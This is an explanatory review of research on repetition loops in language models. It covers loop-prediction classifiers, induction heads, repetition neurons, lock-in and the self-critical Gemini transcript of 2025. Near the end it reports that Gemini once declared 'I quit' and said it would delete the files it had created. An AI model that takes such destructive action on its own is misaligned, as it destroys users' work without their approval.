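Duan and colleagues did use internal activations, though to predict loops and not to measure uncertainty. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the model's state during repetition from its state during normal reasoning. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the results. For sentence *i*, with average state hᵢ, weights w and a constant b, the score is

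xᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

A positive score means the state resembles repetition. On statement loops, the linear classifier was more than 98 per cent accurate in every model for which the paper reports results. But repeated text is easy to recognise once it is under way, and to predict a loop, the score must rise before the repetition starts.

Single sentences can score highly by chance, so the method adds up evidence over several sentences with a cumulative sum:

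Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal responses. The total grows while scores stay above this average and shrinks when they fall below it, but it never drops below zero. An alarm sounds when the total has stayed above a threshold for a set number of sentences in a row. In this invented example, r is 0.2, the threshold is 1, and the total has to exceed it for three sentences:

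| Sentence | Score | Cumulative sum | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | no |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | yes |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | yes |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | yes, so the alarm sounds |

The researchers tested eight models under greedy decoding, with at least 50 looping and 50 non-looping responses for each. The alarm sounded before 64 to 76 per cent of statement loops. Successful warnings came on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, or 37 to 51 sentences, before the repetition. The alarm also sounded in 24 to 34 per cent of non-looping responses. When the total was not required to stay high for several sentences, the method caught more loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40 and 62 per cent.

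The method raised false alarms in a quarter to a third of normal responses, which is evidence that the state it detects is not sufficient to cause a loop. Since most responses do not loop, false alarms would outnumber correct ones for many models. For example, Qwen3-8B fell into statement loops on about 10 per cent of LoopBench problems, and the method caught 64 per cent of its loops with a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent. In 1,000 responses, we would expect 64 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so about one alarm in five would come before a loop.

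These alarms do not directly measure uncertainty, however, because the classifier learned from text that was already repeating. An early alarm may mean that the model is already repeating itself in different words, in which case the method detects the first stage of a loop rather than its cause. The 24 to 36 per cent of loops without an early alarm are also ambiguous, since they may have begun without any uncertainty or the classifier may have missed it.

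The false-alarm rate is also higher than we would expect from how the researchers set the threshold. For each model, they took the highest total among 50 held-out normal responses and multiplied it by at least 1.2. If the test responses came from the same distribution, a new response should exceed the highest of the 50 only about 2 per cent of the time. The calibration and test responses may have differed in length or in their mix of tasks. A longer response gives the total more chances to climb, so some alarms could reflect length more than an approaching loop.

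In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used a similar classifier to detect repetition already under way. They divided responses from distilled DeepSeek models into paragraphs and marked a paragraph as repetitive if it was nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one. Their classifier read the model's internal state at the line break after each paragraph. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 78 to 94 per cent accurate, depending on the benchmark and temperature. This is evidence that the internal state contains information about repetition that another program can read, but not that the model uses it. The result is therefore narrower than their conclusion that models are "self-aware" when trapped in a loop. The main experiments do not measure entropy.

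Their method for stopping loops provides better evidence about dead ends. The program cuts a response off after a classifier flags two paragraphs in a row as repetitive. On the GSM8K word problems, this reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.76 to 78.24 per cent at temperature 0.6. So on at least 11 per cent of the problems, the model would have answered correctly if it had not been cut off. In those cases a way forward existed, and the classifier had either raised a false alarm or caught a repetition that the model would have escaped. When the program instead prompted the model to finish its answer after the cut, accuracy returned to 89.69 per cent.

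Duan and colleagues tried a similar remedy, inserting an instruction to conclude and give the answer. When they inserted it after three repetitions of a sentence, the models finished their chain of thought within 4,000 tokens in 58 to 82 per cent of cases. Inserting it at the early warning raised the range to 66 to 88 per cent, or one to four more responses out of 50 in each model. An exit evidently becomes likely once the context includes an instruction to finish, even after a loop has started. The test does not show whether the answers were correct.

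### Loops that start with repeating digits

Numerical loops fit the fallback explanation less well. Duan and colleagues attribute them to calculations whose correct output is long and periodic. A run of zeros or a recurring decimal fills the recent text with a pattern, and the model continues it. The model need not be stuck, or even uncertain, when the pattern begins.

One LoopBench problem asks for the first 250 decimal places of 1 ÷ 193. The digits repeat every 192 places, so the last 58 digits of a correct answer are copies of the first 58. In its chain of thought, gpt-oss-20B carried out the long division up to step 192, where the remainder correctly returned to 1. It then began to write out the whole decimal, went wrong after a few dozen digits, and repeated a block of about 25 digits until the end of the response. The model had already computed the full cycle and failed while copying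 it out, which is closer to losing one's place in a list than to running out of things to write.

Some of the numerical loops that the benchmark counts may not be errors. An example problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes each zero as a separate token, this answer meets the definition of a numerical loop. The researchers write that they capped the required precision at 500 digits to prevent such confusion, but this example exceeds the cap. It is unclear how many problems have the same fault, so the numerical rates are less reliable than the statement rates.

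Base and instruct models had numerical loops about as often as reasoning models did, although they express doubt far less often. This also suggests that looping does not always require hesitation.

### Changing the uncertainty

To show that uncertainty causes loops, researchers need to change it and see whether the rate of looping changes. Duan and colleagues examined the text and probabilities around real loops, but did not vary what the models knew. Their closest approach to an intervention was to run the open models at three temperatures:

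| Model | Kind of loop | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | statement | 61.43% | 44.86% | 3.86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | numerical | 30.64% | 17.14% | 14.86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | numerical | 51.43% | 19.04% | 14.57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | statement | 33.43% | 13.43% | 9.00% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | numerical | 19.71% | 27.81% | 38.86% |

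Raising the temperature spreads out the next-token distribution, but statement loops nearly disappeared in the first model as the temperature rose. High entropy at the output is therefore not enough to cause loops. Xie and colleagues found a similar effect on a set of mathematics problems, where the share of repetitive paragraphs from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 45.4 per cent at temperature 0 to 10.9 per cent at 0.6.

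The fallback explanation is consistent with these results, because a higher temperature reduces copying's probability advantage over the alternatives. But temperature does not change what the model has learned, and Duan and colleagues changed two other sampling limits at the same time, so the table does not isolate even the effect of temperature.

Phi-4-reasoning is an exception. Its numerical loops became more common as the temperature rose, possibly because fewer responses got stuck in a statement loop before reaching the long run of digits where a numerical loop could begin.

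A more direct intervention would insert the hesitation itself. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models their own completed answers followed by a cue to reconsider, beginning with "Wait". It compared the effect on accuracy in the 20 per cent of responses with the highest average entropy with the effect in the rest. The same procedure could test the account of statement loops if it also counted loops. If the added "Wait" caused loops only in the high-entropy group, that would be good evidence that uncertainty contributes, but if it caused them equally in both groups, the word itself would be the more likely trigger.

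Repetition can also take hold when the model has no task to fail at. *LoopGuard* (2026) cites earlier work in which specially constructed prompts reliably drove models into sustained repetition. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), researchers built an input from a passage about a cemetery followed by many copies of a sentence describing the cemetery as a peaceful place, and recorded the probability of each next token. The probabilities of the repeated tokens rose quickly and levelled off near 1. The text contained no question and no failed attempt, so the rise in probability did not depend on a dead end. The same was true of the random phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested.

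## How copying makes further copying more likely

Suppose a model has just repeated a sentence and has a 70 per cent chance of repeating it again. If that chance stayed the same, ten more copies would follow only about 3 per cent of the time. In lock-in, however, each copy lowers the chance of leaving the loop. If each copy halved it, from 30 per cent to 15 and so on, ten more copies would follow 51 per cent of the time, and almost none of the loops that got that far would ever end.

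### One sentence, a hundred times

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured lock-in in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", both uses of "oranges" follow "I love", but only the second comes after an earlier copy of the sentence.

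The experiment used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three groups, a single earlier copy made over 90 per cent of tokens more probable than the first time. The average probability rose with further copies and then levelled off. Ordinary sentences, which start out more probable than random strings, rose faster and levelled off at a high probability after a few copies. Greedy decoding produces sentences of highly probable tokens, so a model's own output is the kind of text it most easily gets stuck repeating.

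Only 0.02 per cent of the sentences in the model's training data repeated the one before, so the model did not learn this tendency from frequent examples.

More recently, researchers have found that much stronger models also show lock-in, and have looked for the parts of the network that produce it. Duan and colleagues compared the internal state of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive cycles of a loop. The states grew more alike with each cycle until they were almost identical. The next-token distribution depends on the final state, so nearly identical states give nearly the same distribution, which leaves little to make one cycle end differently from the one before.

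### Induction heads

These language models contain many attention heads. For each new token, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1, and gathers information from each token in proportion to its weight. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, as a central copying mechanism in these models.

Take the sequence a b c d e c d, where the next token of the loop is e.

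1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of e now carries the information that d came before it.
2. The current token is d. The induction head compares it with these records, finds the match, and puts most of its weight on e.
3. The head raises the score of e as the next token.
4. If decoding selects e, the current token is now e. The earlier e had c after it, so the head raises the score of c, and the cycle continues.

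*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the record-keeping in step 1, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains the attention and scoring in steps 2 and 3. The process does not depend on what the tokens mean or on whether the model has a task.

In the same example, something other than an induction head must have produced the first repeated token, the second c. The sequence at that point was a b c d e, and e had not occurred before, so the head had no match. In ordinary text, a new sentence usually follows a full stop or a line break. That token has occurred many times with different words after it, so an induction head has many matches that support different next words.

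Matches accumulate as a loop continues. In a simplified head, suppose each matching position has a raw weight of 1 and all the other text together has a raw weight of 3. After k copies, the share of attention on the matches is

k / (k + 3)

This is 25 per cent after one copy, 50 per cent after three and 75 per cent after nine. It rises quickly and then flattens, like the probabilities that Xu and colleagues measured.

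Raising a token's score multiplies its odds, which may explain why models get stuck repeating probable sentences faster. If copying multiplies the odds by 100, a token with a starting probability of 10 per cent rises to 92 per cent, while one that starts at 0.01 per cent reaches only 1 per cent.

According to the *Primer*, induction heads can also match loosely, so that a word related to an earlier one leads the model to predict something related to what followed the earlier word. This loose matching could contribute to degenerate text. The *Primer* also describes a mechanism that suppresses copying, which keeps a model from completing "All's fair in love and" with a second "love". A model's tendency to copy therefore depends on the balance between components that promote copying and those that oppose it.

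*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the ability to continue a repeated sequence appears early and abruptly in training, even in smaller models. This fits Ivgi and colleagues' finding that Pythia mostly repeated itself early in its training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* tested models on random sequences whose second half repeats the first. Ordinary models copied less accurately as the gap between the halves grew, so recent text should be easier to copy than text from far back.

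### Repetition neurons

In each layer, the attention heads are followed by a feed-forward network, which contains thousands of units called neurons. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when text repeats. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four base models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. They then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the second copy began with its average over the next 30. Only a small number of neurons showed a large increase, and the activity of those with the largest increases kept growing as the loop continued.

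Hiraoka and Inui then switched off these neurons in 100 new looping texts per model, starting at the token where the repetition began. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25 per cent, or 35 per cent with the best settings, and the rest of the text stayed coherent. Switching off random neurons had less effect. They infer that these neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the repetition, but this figure is hard to interpret because other parts of the network may take over when some neurons are switched off.

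In the reverse experiment, the researchers took texts that had not looped and raised the activity of the same neurons from the 51st token onwards. This caused more of the texts to loop. Raising random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the network, regardless of which neurons are raised.

In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel sink drains. Without the intervention, it went on to explain what they are. When the neurons' activation was raised, it finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The model had a good continuation available, so a stronger tendency to copy was enough to start this loop without a dead end.

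The relationship between these neurons and induction heads is less clear. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* cites 2025 work by Doan and colleagues in which repetition neurons often amplify signals from induction heads. Hiraoka and Inui found some of the neurons in the same layers as induction heads in Gemma-2B, but no strong alignment in Pythia or Llama. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) examines directions in a model's internal state that are associated with repetition, rather than individual neurons. It reports that deactivating these directions reduced repetition in three models without harming performance.

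### Natural loops and prompted copying

Researchers often study copying by giving a model a repeated pattern, because this setup is easy to control. The results tell us about loops that arise from ordinary text only if both kinds of repetition use the same parts of the network. *Repetitions are not all alike* compared the two in Pythia models, using ordinary text prompts that led to loops and prompts that called for copying.

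In the first version of the paper, the main model had 1.4 billion parameters. In natural loops, its confidence was already high in the early cycles, and activity was spread over many attention heads. In prompted copying, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle as a few heads became active. Under nucleus sampling, prompted copies stayed close to the greedy version, especially when the prompt contained several cycles, while natural loops often continued with different words.

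The revised version tracks both kinds of repetition through training. Prompted copying depends on a network of attention heads that specialises gradually, while natural repetition appears early and has no clear circuit. In natural loops, the model attends heavily to tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. The paper suggests that the model falls back on this when it cannot retrieve relevant context.

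This is a problem for any account that explains natural loops by induction heads alone. The heads may matter more in later cycles, when the two cases became more alike, so one mechanism could start a loop and another could sustain it. The distinction may also depend on model size, because the same two heads were active in both cases in the smallest Pythia model. The experiments did not include instruct or reasoning models.

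### Where attention goes during a loop

Duan and colleagues found that attention in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is concentrated at both ends of the text. The first few tokens receive a lot of weight, as earlier research had found, and so do the most recent ones, which the researchers define as the last 128. The middle, which may contain most of the reasoning, receives much less.

In normal writing, the 128-token window gives the model a useful view of what it has just written. In a loop, the window soon contains nothing new. Seven copies of a 20-token sentence are enough to fill it. Duan and colleagues found that repeated text outside the window also attracted more attention as the loop continued. Since attention weights add up to 1, any extra weight on the copies leaves less for everything else, including the question.

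They conclude that attention to the copies makes the model more confident in producing another, which adds more text to attend to. This mechanism is plausible, but their measurements only show attention and confidence rising together. The copies also make up a growing share of the text, so the total attention they receive could increase even if each token received no more than before. To establish the cause, researchers would have to block attention to the repeated text during a loop and see whether the model stops repeating itself.

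### One looping example in a thousand

A model can learn lock-in from very few examples. In the star-graph task, Pipis and colleagues changed one training walk in a thousand so that it went back and forth between the start and the root forever. They then measured the model's probability of jumping back to the start at each visit to the root, across 4,000 greedy walks. This probability rose towards 1 as a loop continued, but stayed roughly constant in a model trained without the looping walks.

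A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. An ideal learner would have to judge from the walk so far whether it is an ordinary walk or one of the endless ones. Let r be the share of endless walks in training and c the chance that an ordinary walk jumps back from the root. Counting only the choices made at the root, the probability that a walk is endless after k returns is

w = r / (r + (1 − r) × cᵏ)

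and the probability of another return is w + (1 − w) × c. With r = 0.001 and c = 0.3, the values are:

| Returns so far | Probability that the walk is endless | Probability of another return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.38 |
| 6 | 58% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 99% | 1.00 |

At first, the rare examples of looping have no visible effect. After eight returns, an ordinary walk is so unlikely to have produced the sequence that the model should expect the loop to continue. This lock-in is consistent with the training data. Any mistake came earlier, when the model entered a loop that an ordinary walk would have left.

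Removing most of the looping examples would only delay the effect. If only one walk in a million were endless, the two explanations would become equally likely after about 12 returns instead of six. Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models may learn the same thing from a few pretraining texts that repeat a passage many times.

The calculation implies that an improbable sentence should lock in faster, because its repetition is harder to attribute to chance, but Xu and colleagues found that improbable sentences lock in more slowly. Their result fits better with a copying component that adds to a token's score.

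Loops may persist partly for reasons other than copying. In the star graphs where small preferences cause the loops, Pipis and colleagues found that the model's top-ranked next step was the same at consecutive visits to the root 80 per cent of the time. Its second-ranked step stayed the same 60 per cent of the time, even though greedy decoding never takes that step and so the model had not chosen it earlier and could not be copying that choice. A model can therefore return to the same preference simply because it is in a similar position again.

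### Repetition in the training text

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* describes the main experiment on how far repetition in ordinary training data causes repetition in the output. In 2023, Li and colleagues sorted the text of five datasets by how repetitive it was and trained GPT-2 models on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Randomly blocking attention to repeated words during training substantially reduced this repetition. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, this also worked in larger models and in instruct models.

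Two other training methods support the link. The survey reports that Sahin and colleagues trained models without any reward for predicting tokens that an induction head could have predicted. Verbatim copying fell by 66 per cent, yet the models beat ordinary ones on 13 of 21 tasks that involve learning from examples in the prompt without copying them. Xu and colleagues trained against lock-in itself. They fed their model repeated sentences and used the loss

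−log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|)

where Pₙ is the probability of a token in the nth copy. The loss is lowest when each copy has λ times the probability of the one before. With λ = 0.5, for instance, a token at 0.4 should fall to 0.2 and then 0.1. The trained model looped less and predicted ordinary text as well as before. Developers cannot simply remove copying altogether, because names and technical terms have to recur in any long document.

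The census paper gives reason to doubt that training text fully explains repetition. It started models from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, based only on the last two tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the starts ended in one token repeating forever, compared with 5 per cent in GPT-Neo-125M, a model of similar size trained on the same text. Removing near-duplicates from that text made little difference. The share was 46 per cent in the standard Pythia-410M and 43 per cent in the version trained without them.

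The test is very different from normal use, though. With a window of 16 tokens instead of two, four of six models no longer ended this way at all. The "deduplicated" Pythia was also trained on much of its text twice, because the smaller collection ran out before training finished. Li and colleagues changed the training data and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than comparing finished models.

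### A constant pull or a response to uncertainty

Lock-in can explain why a loop lasts but not where the first copy came from, because it works on any repeated text. The word "fallback" suggests that the tendency to copy gets stronger when the model is uncertain, but the tendency could also be constant and affect the output only when other signals are weak.

Suppose the copy's score is always 2 and the temperature is 1. If the model has a clear next step with a score of 5, the probability of copying is about 5 per cent. If it has only seven poor alternatives, each with a score of 0.9, as in the invented dead end earlier, the probability is 30 per cent. That is about six times as high, although the copy's score is the same.

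The output probabilities don't show whether the copy's score rises at a dead end or the scores of the alternatives fall. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raising the copy's score by two points has the same effect as lowering every alternative's by two. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to look inside the network just before the first copy and compare dead ends with ordinary points in the text that offer as much to copy. Induction heads and repetition neurons should be more active at dead ends if copying is a response to uncertainty, and about equally active at both if the tendency to copy is constant. A third possibility is that the components that normally oppose copying become weaker at a dead end.

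Hiraoka and Inui recorded neurons at the right moment, but their recordings cannot be used to answer this question because they selected neurons that were less active before the repetition than during it. A neuron that became active at the dead end, before the repetition began, would have been less likely to be selected.

For now, it seems more likely that the pull toward copying is constant than that it is triggered when the model has no viable next action. Induction heads respond to a match with earlier text whether or not the model has a problem to solve, and one earlier copy is enough to raise the probability of most tokens. The attention to line breaks in natural loops also looks more like a loss of useful signals than a stronger tendency to copy. Loops in small base models are also too common to need a special trigger. Under greedy decoding, 82.5 per cent of ordinary text prompts led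 Pythia-1.4B into repetition, and it is unlikely that so many had no reasonable continuation.

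## Why the repeated text is often about the model itself

A tendency to copy would apply to any sentence, so it cannot by itself explain why the model insults itself in the best-known repetition loop. In July 2025, Reddit user Level-Impossible13 left Google's Gemini working on a compiler (a program that translates source code into code a computer can run) in the code editor Cursor. The user returned to a long log of failed repairs and self-criticism.

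### The Gemini transcript

PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* gives the fullest account of the log. At first Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about its latest repair. Two attempts later it called itself "an absolute fool" for missing an error in a macro. After four more tries it wrote "I am defeated", then made over 20 further attempts while calling itself "a monument to hubris" and "a broken man". It kept working on the code throughout. In one passage quoted in Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*, it identified the problem as backwards operands and also wrote "I am going to have a stroke."

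In its final report, Gemini apologised and wrote that it was a disgrace to its profession, its family and its species. The list continued with the planet, the universe, all possible and impossible universes, and finally everything and nothing. Gemini then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row.

The user who posted the log predicted that readers would not believe it was authentic. On 7 August 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug" on X and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". A company spokesperson told Ars Technica, in a statement that Windows Central reprints, that the bug affected less than 1 per cent of Gemini traffic. Google was still working on a fix but had already shipped updates that addressed the problem.

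A figure of less than 1 per cent could correspond to very different numbers of loops, depending on what "traffic" means. If it means tokens, loops count heavily because they are long. For example, if one response in 10,000 loops for 60,000 tokens and the others average 600, loops make up about 1 per cent of all tokens. It is also unclear whether the figure covers every loop or only the self-critical ones.

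Gemini called itself a fool more than 20 attempts before it began repeating the same sentence 86 times, so a looping bug would account for the repetition but not for the earlier insult. Kilpatrick's post also does not explain why the repeated sentence was self-critical.

### From a failure report to a verbatim loop

The end of the transcript has three parts. The wording of the first comes from Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025).

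| Part | Text | What changes between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Failure report | "I have failed you. I am a failure." | Most of the wording |
| One sentence with a changing noun | "I am a disgrace to my profession", then family, species, planet and so on | The noun |
| Verbatim loop | "I am a disgrace", 86 times | Nothing |

This is close to the order Ivgi and colleagues found in lists, where correct items came first, then inventions, then repeats. Gemini had in fact failed, then it invented a family, then it repeated itself. The middle part also fits their description of degenerate text. However, a human writer might choose the same widening list for effect, and one transcript that spread because of its ending cannot confirm a general order.

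Copying can account for most of the words in the list. After several sentences that begin "I am a disgrace to", the opening is easy to predict and only the noun is left to choose. Most nouns are broader than the one before. The verbatim loop began once the list reached "everything" and "nothing", apparently because no broader noun remained.

But the number of earlier matches does not explain the change. After the first bare "I am a disgrace", the context held about a dozen sentences in which "to" followed "disgrace" and only one that ended at "disgrace". A copying mechanism that gave every match equal weight would have added "to" again. Perhaps the latest copy had more weight, or perhaps "to" had become improbable because no good noun was left to follow it.

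Lock-in is easier to infer, because 85 further copies would have even a 50 per cent chance of occurring only if each copy had about a 99.2 per cent chance of leading to another.

### Inheritance

On the simplest account, a self-critical loop needs no cause beyond its first apology, which the model copies once it runs out of repairs.

The main difficulty is that a debugging log contains far more code than self-criticism. Suppose each attempt adds 400 tokens of code and test output and 20 tokens of self-criticism. Self-criticism would then make up about 5 per cent of the text, so a model that copied a passage at random would repeat code or test output about 19 times out of 20.

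The position of the text could explain why Gemini repeated statements about itself. Language models give recent tokens a lot of attention, and Gemini's loop came at the end of a report in which it had stopped writing code. By then, the most recent text was almost entirely sentences about being a disgrace. But this does not explain why the model wrote such a report.

Researchers could test inheritance by taking a log like this one, replacing every apology with a neutral sentence such as "The test still fails", and letting the model continue. The model should loop as often as before, but the repeated text should be about the test rather than the model. If the self-criticism still appeared, something other than copying would have to be producing it.

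### Ease

Self-criticism may also be one of the few things a model can easily write after a failure. The argument has four premises:

1. After a failed repair, a useful next sentence needs a fact that the model lacks, such as which line contains the error.
2. A sentence about the model's own failure needs no new fact. "I am a fool" fits after any failed test in any programming language.
3. Self-criticism can therefore keep a moderate probability at every failure, while the probability of a repair spreads over many candidates.
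4. Writing the sentence leaves the bug in place, so the model faces the same choice again.

This makes self-criticism a cyclic action, like the jump back to the start in the star graphs of Pipis and colleagues.

Many other sentences are as easy to produce as self-criticism. Suppose five possible repairs have a probability of 0.10 each, rereading the file has 0.18, and restating the error and self-criticism have 0.16 each. Each of the three easy steps is more likely than any single repair, but greedy decoding selects rereading, the most likely step. Ease can therefore explain why the model does not attempt another repair, but not why it produces self-criticism instead of another easy step.

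Rereading files seems to be a real alternative. In *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user tallies what Gemini 3.5 Flash did during one stalled coding task: 160 file reads, 25 directory listings, four commands and two file writes. Reading and listing made up 97 per cent of its actions, not counting messages. According to the user, the model started over at least four times and read the same files again. This is one user's unverified complaint, but it describes the same kind of cycle, with rereading files as the easy step instead.

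If models criticize themselves partly because it is easy, self-criticism should become more common as repairs become harder to find, and less common when the model has an easy step that also provides information. For example, a tool that reports the failing line should reduce self-criticism even without a change in training.

### A learned character

Programmers who cannot fix a bug sometimes blame their own stupidity, and a model trained on their writing can learn that such sentences follow failed tests. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to failure as an assistant, and could make self-blame more or less likely. On this account, Gemini wrote what a character who blames itself for failure would write.

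Versions of this idea appeared soon after the transcript spread. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* (2025) cites a commenter who attributed the responses to people's posts about code they could not fix, and PC Gamer's writer suggested much the same. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* (2025) describes The Register's theory that Gemini had instead picked up the traits of gloomy fictional robots such as C-3PO and Marvin the Paranoid Android. Neither explanation came with a test, but the wording fits programmers better. Marvin mostly complains that his work is beneath him, whereas Gemini wrote that it was not good enough for the work, and "a broken man" with a profession and a family describes a human.

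Training text alone is a weak explanation, because AI companies train on much of the same internet and their models still respond to failure very differently. The account therefore depends on post-training, and there is some support for this. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found in *Gemma Needs Help* that post-training increased expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and reduced them in two other model families. Even so, a learned character can only explain part of the transcript. It does not explain the verbatim loop, because programmers do not usually write the same sentence 86 times.

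If a learned character explains why the repeated text is about the model, models with different post-training should respond differently to the same failed repair from the first sentence. Self-blame should also appear in short responses that never loop. Retraining a model to report failures calmly should change what its loops are about but have little effect on how many there are.

### An internal state

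In the most ambitious account, the self-criticism and the failure to stop have a common cause inside the network. Repeated failure would produce a distress-like representation, meaning a pattern of activations that also appears when the model processes text about distress. This pattern, which need not involve any feeling, would make self-critical words more probable and make the model less likely to stop or try something different.

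A model presumably has to represent distress to write about it, just as it represents whales to write about whales. Finding that representation during a self-critical loop would therefore prove little, since the words already in the context could have produced it. The distinctive claim is that the representation also keeps the model from stopping, and one of the Gemini cases seems to contradict this. In June 2025, the engineer Duncan Haldane posted a Gemini response that *Self-loathing AI* (Cook, 2025) quotes at length. Gemini began with "I quit", wrote that the code and the test were cursed and that it was a fool, and ended by writing that it would delete the files it had created. Whatever produced the self-criticism did not prevent the model from exiting, although the exit was destructive.

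In a less clear case, a user asked Gemini to merge several API files into one. According to BGR's *Gemini Has A Major Confidence Problem*, Gemini wrote "I give up" and "I am done", but continued with a series of insults, including "dunderhead", "half-wit" and "nitwit". It did not select the end-of-sequence token after saying it was done.

The model's statements about itself are not good evidence about what happens inside the network, because they fit the conversations they came from. BGR quotes Gemini's reply to an encouraging user, which described watching the machinery of its mind "from this side of the glass". When Android Authority's reporter asked about the self-critical responses, Gemini replied that it was "an AI without feelings or a sense of self". Soligo and colleagues also leave open whether such text reflects internal states, deliberate roleplay or patterns learned from training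 data.

The pattern would support this account only if it appeared before the first self-critical word and predicted whether the model later stopped. Suppressing the pattern without changing the context should then reduce self-criticism and make the model stop sooner. If copying alone sustains the loop, the model should keep repeating itself even with the pattern suppressed.

### How the accounts combine

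These accounts answer partly different questions, so several could be true at once.

| Account | What it mainly explains | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Why a loop keeps its subject | Replace the apologies in the context with neutral reports | As many loops, but about the failed test |
| Ease | Why the model does not write another repair | Add an easy step that provides information | Less self-criticism |
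| Learned character | The first self-critical sentence and its tone | Change the post-training and keep the task | A different tone, with about as many loops |
| Internal state | Self-criticism together with a failure to stop | Suppress the internal pattern and keep the context | Less self-criticism and earlier stopping |

Copying can explain why a loop persists even if something else produced the first self-critical sentence. That sentence could come from a learned character, an internal state or both. These two sources are hard to separate because any post-training that teaches a character also changes the network's activations.

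This combination could make two models with the same tendency to loop look very different. Suppose each falls into a sentence loop on 1 per cent of failed tasks and copies a recent sentence at random. If half of the recent sentences are self-critical in the first model and one in 50 in the second, self-critical loops will occur on 0.5 per cent of failed tasks in the first and 0.02 per cent in the second. Users would see 25 times as many in the first, even though both models copy in the same way.

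### Loops about something else

Many loops contain no self-reference, including the digit loops in long division and the one in which a small reasoning model kept explaining that the letters in a word were in alphabetical order. The case studies by Duan and colleagues include a similar loop about a logic puzzle set on a four-dimensional cube. Phi-4-reasoning-plus restated one of the rules, that opposite vertices add up to 34, and began comparing two versions of its wording. It quoted less and less of the rule until it was repeating only "Opposite vertices".

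This loop developed much like Gemini's. A full sentence came first, then shortened versions, and finally a fragment that repeated unchanged. The repeated text was about a rule for a cube, so a loop can develop this way without self-blame or distress. Inheritance easily accounts for the loop because the rule was in the prompt, and so does ease because quoting a rule requires no new deduction.

Gemini models can loop about other subjects too. In *Gemini 3 "I should always be" derailment*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a long series of instructions about unfinished tasks. Most had the form "If you are not sure, you should check your work", with a new condition and action each time. The series began with the names of three pending tasks from a to-do list, so its subject probably came from the context. In *A Serious Wake-Up Call Before I/O*, a user on Google's developer forum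 complains about Gemini loops that repeated "Done" and "Outputting".

These reports fit inheritance better than a general tendency in Gemini to turn every dead end into self-criticism. But they involve later models than the 2025 transcript, and Google had promised a fix by then. The fix may have changed the tone of the model's responses to failure without removing the loops, as we would expect if the self-criticism came from a learned character.

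Many loops fall between these and Gemini's, expressing doubt without blame. Duan and colleagues describe the kinds of sentence that recur in loops as mostly "introspective reflection and self-doubt", but their examples are much milder than "I am a disgrace". Of the 26 they list for two models, ten contain "I" or "me", as in "let me think differently". Three mention a possible mistake or being stuck, and none is an insult. The examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so these figures are not rates. They do show that the share of loops "about the model itself" could be large or close to zero, depending on whether "I'm stuck" counts.

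### Self-criticism that grows without repeating

The longest part of the Gemini transcript is hard to explain by inheritance. Over more than 20 attempts, Gemini's descriptions of itself grew harsher, and many were new. A model that only copied earlier words would not go from "an absolute fool" to "a monument to hubris". Soligo and colleagues also found that Gemma's expressions of distress grew stronger as users kept rejecting its answers.

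A broader form of inheritance could explain this, because language models can continue a trend as well as a string of words. After three increasingly harsh sentences, the most probable fourth may be even harsher. The list that widens from profession to universe would be another example. On this view, the model starts repeating text verbatim once the trend can go no further.

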